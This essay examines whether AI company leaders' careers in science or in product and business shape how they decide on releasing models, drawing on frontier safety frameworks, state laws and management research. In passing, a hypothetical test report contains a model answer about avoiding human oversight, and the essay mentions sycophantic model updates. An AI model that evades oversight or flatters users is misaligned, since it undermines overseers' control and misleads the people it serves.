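Founders or co-founders lead seven of the nine companies or divisions: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral. Four are scientists and three are businesspeople. Few of them would still be in charge if boards treated AI companies like the start-ups in these studies. On this explanation, a leader's background depends mostly on who started the company and should stay the same as the business grows.

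Four of the seven companies were only about three years old in 2026, so their boards have had little time to replace anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are older. If each had an even chance of losing its founder by now, as Wasserman's figures suggest, the chance of all three keeping theirs would be one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). All three have kept theirs, which is unusual but could still be luck.

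AI founders might also last longer for several specific reasons. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) studied companies in several industries and found that founders were more likely to remain chief executive when the top management team had more specialised technical knowledge. AI companies have a great deal of such knowledge. Founders can also protect themselves with voting rights, as Anthropic's have done, and researchers may threaten to leave with a founder they trust. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

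Four of the leaders run organisations they did not found. Wang and Suleyman head AI divisions, while Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella rose to the top of Google and Microsoft. None of the four is a research leader. With so few cases this could be chance, but it suggests that scientists usually reach the top of an AI company by starting one. If Amodei or Hassabis left, the board or owner might well choose someone with a different background.

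The founders' own money also supports part of the funding explanation. Liang paid for DeepSeek with his hedge fund's profits, and Musk was already extremely rich when he started xAI. An earlier business career can therefore help someone found an AI company, even if investors are happy to back scientists later.

### Why leaders' backgrounds are not random

When a board does choose a chief executive, it tends to pick someone whose skills match the company's strategy. *CEOs With Marketing Backgrounds* (Srinivasan and Parrino, 2010) examined 552 appointments at 412 large American public companies between 1990 and 2005, and classified people by the kind of work they had spent the most years doing. Only 8% of the new chief executives came from marketing or sales, 10% from finance or law, and 82% from operations, a group that also included the few from research and development.

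Srinivasan and Parrino used advertising spending divided by sales to measure how much each company relied on making its products stand out. They then used a logit model to estimate how a company's characteristics change the probability that it appoints a marketing chief. Companies that spent more on advertising relative to sales were more likely to appoint one. The link was stronger at companies that also spent heavily on research and development, which may need someone to sell what their scientists invent. The sample had only about 44 marketing chiefs, so the more detailed results are less reliable than the main one.

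Share prices, accounting results and volatility changed by similar amounts after both kinds of appointment. Good matching could explain this even if a leader's background matters. If every board picks the right kind of leader for its company, no kind will do better overall. There was some sign that the match mattered in the quarter of companies that advertised most, where market share rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points under the 19 marketing chiefs and 4.3 points under the 97 others.

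Matching leaders to companies makes it hard to tell whether a leader's background affects safety. Suppose there are 20 companies. The ten that sell to consumers test a new model for four weeks, and the ten that sell to industry test for eight, whoever is in charge. Boards put product leaders in charge of eight of the consumer companies but only two of those that sell to industry.

| | Run by product leaders | Run by other leaders | Testing time |
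|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer companies | 8 | 2 | 4 weeks |
| Industrial companies | 2 | 8 | 8 weeks |
| Average testing time | 4.8 weeks | 7.2 weeks | |

In this example, product leaders appear to cut testing by 2.4 weeks, although the leader has no influence on testing time. The gap is a selection effect, meaning a difference between groups that comes from who enters them rather than from the effect of being in them. Comparing only companies of the same kind would remove the gap here, but real companies differ in many ways that outsiders can't observe.

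Selection can also hide a real effect. If a board hired a cautious scientist because it was worried about reckless launches, the company might still look riskier than its rivals, even if the scientist had made it much safer.

The same problem applies to Simo's appointment. Altman created the post because OpenAI had already become a large consumer business, so the company would probably have made more commercial decisions over the following year even if he had hired a scientist.

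## Who decides whether a model is released

A leader's background can affect a release decision only if the leader has a real choice. A chief executive who had to follow fixed rules, or whom others could easily outvote, would make much the same decisions whether they had worked in sales or physics. Most of the rules on releasing models are in safety frameworks that the companies write themselves.

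### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could do severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development.

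OpenAI's staff test each model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI folded its safety organisation into research, the Financial Times reported that it had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for the three areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would assess models and safeguards from inside the company.

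The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", meaning dangers that remain after the safeguards. He can reject the group's advice or decide without hearing it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse his decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but a release does not need the board's advance approval. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results and its reasons, though it can leave out details to protect safety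 or trade secrets.

OpenAI does not require the designated person to have scientific training. Sam Altman could delegate a decision to Greg Brockman, an engineering leader, or to Jakub Pachocki, a research leader, without changing the framework.

These rules probably still applied in December 2026, but OpenAI has promised to change the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds to a new model. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, listed no replacement between 7 October and 9 November.

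### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The company's specialists first assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

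Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, which no executive below the chief executive has at OpenAI. Whether the officer would use it depends largely on whom they report to, since an officer may hesitate to block a release that their boss wants.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they have to approve the Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

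Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside experts must review the report if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees.

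### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks the other three companies published in 2025 are less clear about who makes the final decision on releasing a model. All three companies rely mainly on their own staff for testing and publish some of the results.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of such a body, two at DeepMind and one at Google. It did not specify whether Demis Hassabis or Sundar Pichai could overrule the other.

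Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* gives the release decision to a "leadership team", which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not list the team's members, so readers cannot tell from the framework alone how much of the decision belongs to Mark Zuckerberg or Alexandr Wang.

xAI relied more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* set a limit of one answer in 20 to forbidden questions about subjects such as biological weapons. xAI planned to put named staff in charge of particular risks, but did not specify who approves a release. A numerical limit may seem to leave little to judgement, but someone still has to choose the questions and the number.

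### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same lack of clarity more widely. In December 2025 they scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including these five, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance. The researchers gave each company a score on every criterion, with quotations and reasons.

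Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The median for governance, which covers decision-making as well as advice, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency, was 20%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could have better rules.

Most of the 12 companies left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, three companies scored 25%, and the rest scored 0%. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

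The scores measure written commitments, so a company that is more careful in practice than on paper will score badly. They also involve judgement, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had led the work that supplied its benchmark. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Even a clear framework can leave a leader with a lot of freedom. OpenAI's, for example, gives the final decision to one person.

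### How much choice the rules leave

Management scholars call this freedom discretion. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein developed the idea in *Managerial Discretion* (1987) to reconcile the view that executives shape their companies with the view that circumstances leave them little influence. Hambrick and Finkelstein argued that an executive's influence depends on how much latitude the executive has, which varies with the industry, the organisation and the person. Latitude is wide when constraints are few and when nobody can be sure which action will produce which result.

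A leader's discretion at an AI company is the range of choices that rules, rivals and owners leave open. If Hambrick and Finkelstein were right, a leader's background should matter most where this range is widest.

Much of the discretion in the frameworks comes from imprecise thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's similar threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone with basic training. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as warning signs, but also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached one threshold for automated research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

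Leaders also decide how much danger to accept. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk but doesn't quantify the phrase. Anthropic has to explain publicly why a model's benefits justify its risks, but its own leaders judge whether they do. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

A leader who dislikes a rule may be able to change it. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides, as with a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board decides whether to approve them after consulting the Trust. This is a stronger check, but five versions of the policy still took effect between February and July 2026.

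The frameworks also let companies consider what rivals do. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own. It must rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It makes no such promise if it is in a close race with a careless rival. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

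Discretion can also lead to more caution. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle, and Anthropic has said it can still pause when the policy does not require it. Whether leaders use this flexibility to delay a model or to release it can depend on how careful they are.

### Limits from boards, owners and laws

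Some outside limits can stop a release, while others only require a company to explain its decision. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. The details of New York's law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of Illinois's from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

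| Limit | What it does | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Can stop it |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | Can stop it in that case |
| Anthropic founders' 50.1% of votes | Lets them outvote other shareholders on general matters | None directly; protects leaders from investors |
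| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a framework and fines them for breaking it | Mostly disclosure, but can enforce a company's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Makes large developers publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits from 2028 | Outside checking, but no approval |

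A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one model. Boards also depend on executives for much of their information. Anthropic's Trust has some protection against this, because it receives regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The founders' votes protect them from investors who want faster releases, but not from a board whose majority the Trust elects.

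California's law comes closest to limiting the decision to release a model. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the fine is probably a weaker deterrent than the publicity.

A company may be able to break one of its voluntary rules without breaking the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties and described its *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic also covers some legal requirements in separate documents.

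The state laws drew partly on frameworks that companies had already written, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* pointed out. This may be why the laws mostly require companies to publish their rules and specify little about what those rules should be. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to restrict a model's access to the EU market.

### A model just below the threshold

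In a hypothetical case, a model might help experts create a new biological weapon. Its testers decided in advance that a score of 60% on a set of 100 tasks would be a sign of serious danger, and the model scores 56%.

The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the score, is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the model's true score could plausibly be from 46% to 66%. If the tasks are a fair sample and the testers have no other evidence, the true score has about a one in five chance of being above 60%. If the model still scored 56% overall after 400 more tasks, that chance would fall to about 4%.

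At OpenAI, the testers send the result to the Safety Advisory Group. Because the score is below the warning level, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. It has good reason to ask, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

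If the model counts as Critical, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Altman or the person he designates can order more tests, restrict the model to a few vetted users or release it widely. Either can overrule the group's recommendation unless the board steps in. A leader with a research background might pay more attention to the margin of error, but one with a business background could understand a one in five chance just as well.

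OpenAI faced such a case in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment, according to Constantin, and after more tests it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. The Next Web noted at the time that the company had not said who decided to slow down.

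Anthropic's experts would weigh the score with everything else they knew, because the policy has no numerical cut-off. If the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to the threat, but it would not automatically stop development. The hardest judgement is therefore whether the benefits justify the risk, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together.

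If the two leaders conclude that the model is safe enough in itself, they can release it and inform the board and the Trust. The Trust can ask for an outside review, but the review does not have to be finished before the release. If the leaders argue mainly that rival models already give the same help, they need approval from both the board and the Trust. Because the leaders approve the argument for release, they have some influence over whether anyone else gets a vote.

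## The argument that a leader's career shapes safety decisions

People who expect product and business leaders to take more risks with dangerous models usually rely on four premises:

1. Careers leave lasting habits and knowledge.
2. Product and business careers favour speed and growth, while research careers favour understanding something before using it.
3. Leaders have enough discretion for their own judgement to matter.
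4. The differences between leaders are large enough to change actual decisions, despite pressure from rivals, owners and colleagues.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). The argument is about averages, so one reckless scientist or one careful salesperson doesn't refute it.

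### Whether careers leave lasting habits

The academic version of this idea is upper echelons theory. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's choices and results. Many scholars at the time thought market conditions and the inertia of large organisations left managers little influence, according to *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026). In a later restatement, *Upper echelons theory* (2007), Hambrick made the bolder claim that executives' experiences, values and personalities "greatly influence" how they interpret a situation.

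The theory starts from the fact that executives receive far more information than anyone can take in. Their experience and values filter it in three steps. They look at only part of what is going on, notice only some of what is in that part, and interpret what they notice based on what they already know.

Suppose testers send a chief executive a 200-page report on a new model. A former product manager might start with the comments from trial users, notice that the model refuses too many harmless requests, and assume that one strange answer about avoiding human oversight is a bug. A former researcher might start with the chapter on unexpected behaviour, notice the same answer, and suspect that something went wrong in training. Both would have read the report honestly, but they would go into the release meeting with different worries.

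Bekos and Chari add that executives rely more on past experience when their jobs are very demanding, because they have less time to analyse each problem. If so, background should matter a good deal at AI companies, where leaders make complicated decisions in a hurry.

The best-known evidence for this kind of filter predates the theory. In *Selective Perception* (1958), DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long case study about a steel firm and asked each to name the most important problem facing its new president. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the 17 others. If departments made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance between 3% and 4% of the time. Four of the five production executives wanted to clarify how the firm was organised. The instructor had reminded the group to think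 like the head of a company, but many still picked a problem close to their own work.

However, these executives still worked in their departments, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a person's past from that of their present job. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien treat the experiment as evidence that dividing up work directs people's attention. A sales manager who becomes chief executive might therefore soon start to notice things other than sales.

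Later researchers looked at whole careers and found that background had less effect. In *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988), Walsh recorded managers' entire work histories and gave them a loosely defined business problem. The managers were less narrow than scholars had come to believe. In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (1995), Waller, Huber and Glick found that the kind of work top executives had done did not affect which changes they noticed outside their companies. This result may not apply to safety warnings, which usually come from inside the company.

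In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated both Dearborn and Simon's 1958 experiment and Walsh's study, and concluded that the results had differed because the procedures did. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when researchers encouraged them to list more, whereas Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one. Beyer and colleagues also found that experience in an area was mostly associated with noticing less, and suggested that careers may teach people to overlook some things as well as to notice others.

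These results support a weaker premise than the original one. A career may influence which problem a manager thinks of first, but most managers can see the others if asked. This suggests an easy remedy of requiring leaders to go through a list of possible dangers before each release. In April 2025, for example, nobody asked OpenAI's testers to look for sycophancy.

The claim that a career gives a leader lasting knowledge is easier to defend than the claim that it gives them lasting habits. A physicist who becomes a chief executive can still interpret a margin of error, and a former head of a payments business still knows how fraudsters work. But a leader can hire people who know these things, so a gap in knowledge matters most when the leader does not realise it exists.

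### Speed and understanding

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for the second premise in January 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Chiang published a transcript in *Read With Me*. Amodei said that people with scientific backgrounds, such as himself and Demis Hassabis, lead some AI companies, while entrepreneurs from the social media generation lead others. He argued that scientists have a long tradition of taking responsibility for the technology they build, and that they worry about how it could go wrong because they want to create something for the world. He thought social media entrepreneurs had very different motives, and suggested one might say they had "manipulated" consumers.

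Hassabis has talked more about how he would have liked AI to develop. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins. In an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, transcribed in Versolexis' *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, he said that ideally the best scientists would have worked together in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, and made sure they understood each step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought this might have taken one or two decades longer, but specialised systems like AlphaFold could have helped to cure diseases and find new materials in the meantime. At a Stanford event published by McDowell (2026), he expressed the same wish and put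 the delay at perhaps ten years.

Both men benefit from this picture of scientists. Anthropic and Google compete with OpenAI and Meta for customers, staff and the trust of governments, and a reputation for scientific responsibility helps with all three. Hassabis himself suggested at Stanford that AI companies might have ulterior motives for some of their messages, such as raising money. The claim could still be true, but the two men's interest in it is a reason to look for other evidence.

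Hassabis also urged caution before the commercial race began, when he had less reason to criticise a rival's chatbot. Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis told *Time*, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". But he compared the reckless people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He was complaining about careless scientific work, which fits poorly with the idea that a scientific career makes people careful.

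Amodei's contrast also fits few of the people it seems to describe. Among the heads of the nine main AI companies, only Mark Zuckerberg made his career by founding a social network, although Sam Altman's location-sharing app was similar in some ways. Anthropic itself chose a co-founder of Instagram to run its products, and then a former product manager from Facebook and WhatsApp. Amodei evidently doesn't think that a career in social media disqualifies someone from a senior job in AI, though he could reply that these two work under a scientist.

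Scientists have their own reasons to hurry. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Research also rewards whoever gets a result first. Hassabis enjoys commercial competition too, and responded to the launch of ChatGPT with "This is war", according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, believes scientific discovery is still his main motive. A leader with that motive may be willing to wait before selling a model, but could still rush to build a more powerful one.

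Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business until 2026, wrote in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (Simo, 2025) that she loved technology "not for its own sake" but for its direct effect on people's lives. The memo introduced her to staff and the public, so it showed her in a good light. Still, someone with this attitude might find it easier than a researcher fascinated by the technology to give up a dangerous capability that few users need.

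Upper echelons theory divides leaders differently. Bekos and Chari group marketing with research and development as "output functions", whose managers tend to favour innovation and growth, while managers from production and accounting tend to care more about efficiency. If AI companies follow the same pattern, the more cautious leaders might be those who have kept large systems running, rather than scientists. The comparison is rough because corporate research departments exist to create new products, which was not the purpose of Hassabis's early research on memory.

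Scientific training may even make a leader more likely to dismiss some warnings. Researchers learn not to believe in an effect until the evidence is strong, which protects them from false discoveries. But the first signs of a dangerous capability are often weak, and a leader who waits for strong evidence may act too late. A product manager used to acting on a handful of worrying complaints might respond sooner.

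The most prominent recent counterexample is Alexandr Wang, the business founder who heads Meta's AI division. In November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraints. Wang also criticised others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only question is how to build it safely. After a public backlash, he wrote that "Leaders and leadership matter more than ever".

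Wang gave two examples of restraint. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg wanted to use most of the company's computing power to serve customers rather than to build AI that improves itself. Both are consistent with Wang's warning, but Meta also needs customers to justify its spending on data centres, and it would benefit if its rivals slowed down, so his statement deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's. It does show that a business leader can take the loss of human control seriously, at least in public.

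The second premise is plausible for some careers, such as one spent trying to get people to use an app for longer. But the evidence for a general difference between scientists and everyone else is mostly what interested parties have said about themselves and their competitors.

### What product leaders know

There is also a good argument that product experience improves a leader's safety decisions. Many harms depend on how people use a model, and researchers may not think of those uses. Someone who has run a large consumer service has probably dealt with fraud, harassment, children who lie about their age, and users who get around new rules. They also know how to introduce a change gradually, watch for problems, and reverse the change if necessary.

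This knowledge is more valuable when a product has many users. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A laboratory test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of finding a case. If 800 million people each have one conversation with the model in a week, about 800 of them will get dangerous advice. Someone has to notice those cases, work out what they have in common and decide what to do.

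Hassabis accepts much of this argument, despite his preference for the laboratory. He told Abram that a company cannot fully understand its systems until millions of people have tested them, however good its in-house testing is. He also said that people who build a technology are so close to its flaws that they can fail to see how others will use it. Despite their scientific knowledge, none of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, expected ChatGPT to become so popular, according to Hassabis.

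Simo's career shows how a product leader might learn about such risks. She worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2021 and ran its main app for the last two and a half years. She told *Wired* that Meta had not done well at "anticipating the risks that our products would create in society" (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*). She said she saw immediately on joining OpenAI that it needed to address mental health, and she made this one of her first initiatives.

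Paoli cited an October 2025 audit which found that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent every week. Simo oversaw the introduction of parental controls for teenagers' accounts, and OpenAI was working on a way to predict users' ages so that it could protect younger ones. One would expect practical safeguards like these from someone who has run a social network.

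Her account is limited as evidence because she was a new executive explaining why the public should trust her employer, and nobody knows what a scientist in her post would have done about mental health. She had also been a senior manager at Facebook while the company was failing to anticipate risks. Experience of a failure can make someone more careful, but it can also lead them to see such failures as normal.

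Simo told *Wired* that OpenAI saw new behaviour every week with the features it launched, and that it tried to catch as much bad behaviour as possible and then refine its models. This approach works best when harm shows up quickly and the company can undo the cause, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. It works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence might be an attack. It also fails for downloadable weights, because no company can recall them.

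Product experience is likely to help most with common harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For rare and irreversible harms, a leader needs to take pre-release evidence seriously, and there is less reason to expect a product career to teach that.

### From attitudes to decisions

The safety frameworks leave leaders a lot of discretion, but senior leaders don't all have the same amount. Simo told Business Insider that Altman had given her the responsibilities of a chief executive so she could run her part of OpenAI "with autonomy". Altman deferred to her when he didn't feel strongly about something, and they debated it when he did, according to Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026). By March 2026 she oversaw nearly two-thirds of the company.

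However, Altman had kept research and safety systems under his own control when he created Simo's post. Her background could therefore affect ChatGPT's features more easily than the decision on whether a new model was too dangerous to release. She has had even less influence since July, when she left the post for a part-time advisory role (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*).

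In their work on upper echelons theory, Bekos and Chari report that the backgrounds of a whole top team usually predict a company's choices better than the chief executive's background does. When executives divide up the work and seldom make decisions together, researchers should look at the people responsible for each decision. For a model release, that could mean the chief executive and the head of safety, but not the head of sales.

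Even a leader with plenty of formal power may be unable to act on a preference. Hassabis described the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. If all the companies spent longer on safety, none would lose ground, but if only one does, the others can release their models first. Hassabis would have preferred an international laboratory and a delay of ten years or more, but he told Abram that "we have to deal with the world as we find it". He runs the AI division of a company that releases new models as fast as its rivals.

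His case is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because his preference for slower development is unusually clear and the race has largely overridden it. But his background may still make a difference. DeepMind might be less careful under someone else, and small differences can matter when a decision is close.

The release of AlphaFold's predictions offers some evidence that a scientist's values can influence a company's decision. DeepMind used the system to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins and put them in a free public database. Hassabis thought the structures would have been hugely valuable if kept private, but he believed that no single organisation could make full use of them, and he felt an obligation to the biologists whose public data had trained the system. Google's executives readily agreed to release them.

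However, this was a decision to share something as widely as possible. Scientists have a strong tradition of publishing their work, which was very useful for protein research but could be dangerous if applied to the weights of a powerful model. A research background may therefore make a leader more likely to test thoroughly before a release and to be more open afterwards.

### Three routes from background to decision

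If product leaders did release models sooner than scientists, there would be at least three possible reasons. They call for different responses from a board:

| Route | How it works | If a researcher and a product manager swapped jobs | What a board could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Cautious people are more likely to go into research in the first place | Each would stay as cautious as before | Choose cautious people, whatever their careers |
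| Learned habit | Years of work teach people what to notice and which mistakes to fear | Each would keep the old habits for a while | Train leaders, or give them advisers with other habits |
| Present role | A product career leads to a product job, with its own targets and rewards | Each would take on the priorities of the new job | Change the targets or the reporting line |

Amodei's remarks in Davos involve all three. He mentioned the "selection effects" on social media entrepreneurs, and their way of dealing with consumers sounds like a learned habit. Earlier in the interview, he said "it's very hard to fight your own business incentives". He was glad Anthropic had chosen to sell mainly to businesses, because this reduced its need to keep a billion free users engaged. Amodei therefore doesn't rely on his scientific background alone to keep Anthropic careful, and a product leader could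 choose the same business model.

Selection can also happen when a board chooses a leader. Srinivasan and Parrino found that companies were more likely to appoint a chief executive from marketing if they relied more on making their products stand out. Similarly, product leaders may end up at AI companies that were already in a hurry.

AI companies usually give people jobs that match their pasts, so it is especially hard to separate the effect of a leader's current role from the effect of their career. Chief executives are a better comparison because people with very different backgrounds hold that job. It is even harder to tell whether a career made leaders more or less cautious or whether they were already that way when they entered it. Researchers would have to measure how cautious people were before their careers began and then follow them for years.

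### When a difference in judgement matters

A simple decision model shows how a leader's background and incentives can affect the same decision. A company has an AI model ready and can release it now or delay it for more testing. Let p be the chance that the AI model has a serious flaw, r the chance that more testing would find the flaw if it exists, H the harm the flaw would cause, and C the cost of the delay. The company fixes any flaw it finds.

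If the company releases the model now, the expected harm is p × H. If it waits, it pays C, and the expected harm falls to p × (1 − r) × H. Waiting is better when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

p × r × H > C

Suppose more testing would find 40% of serious flaws, a serious flaw would cause $500 million of harm, and the delay would cost $16 million. A leader who puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5% expects testing to prevent $10 million of harm and releases the model, while one who puts it at 10% expects testing to prevent $20 million and waits. At 8%, the expected benefit of testing equals the cost of the delay.

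A leader's background can affect their estimates of p and H. Someone who has studied how models fail may think a flaw is more likely, and someone who has run a large social network may expect it to hurt more people. Incentives can change C, for example when a rival is about to launch or a bonus depends on this quarter's sales.

| Leader | Chance of a flaw | Harm | Cost of delay | Harm prevented by testing | Choice |
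|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks a flaw is unlikely | 5% | $500 million | $16 million | $10 million | Release |
| Thinks a flaw is more likely | 10% | $500 million | $16 million | $20 million | Wait |
| Expects a flaw to hurt more people | 5% | $1 billion | $16 million | $20 million | Wait |
| Thinks a flaw is more likely, but faces a close rival | 10% | $500 million | $25 million | $20 million | Release |

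Two leaders can both release a model even if one is more worried about it. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether a leader underestimated the danger or gave in to competition. A scientist under heavy pressure and a relaxed product manager can make the same choice for different reasons.

Background matters only when it moves a leader's estimate of the chance of a flaw across the 8% line. Leaders at 1% and 4% would both release the model, and leaders at 15% and 30% would both wait. Good evidence also reduces the influence of background. Suppose a quick check gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, an alarming result raises the 5% estimate to 17% and the 10% estimate to 31%, so both leaders wait. A reassuring result lowers the estimates to about 1% and 3%, so both release. Background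 should therefore have the most influence on close decisions with little good evidence.

Product experience could also change r, the share of flaws that testing finds. A leader who agrees with Hassabis about the limits of in-house testing might think that another month in the laboratory would find only 20% of flaws. With a 10% chance of a flaw, that month would prevent $10 million of expected harm but cost $16 million, so the leader would release the model. Another option is to test the model with a few thousand volunteers. If a month of this would find 40% of flaws for the same $16 million, and do little harm itself, it would be worth the delay because it would prevent $20 million of expected harm.

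This simple model puts a price on every harm, including deaths, and assumes that the leader cares as much about harm to the public as about losses to the company. If the company would pay for only half of the harm and the leader ignored the rest, the leader would favour release even at the 10% estimate. Expected values are also a poor guide when nobody could recover from the disaster, and a leader may then reasonably insist on waiting even if the chance is tiny.

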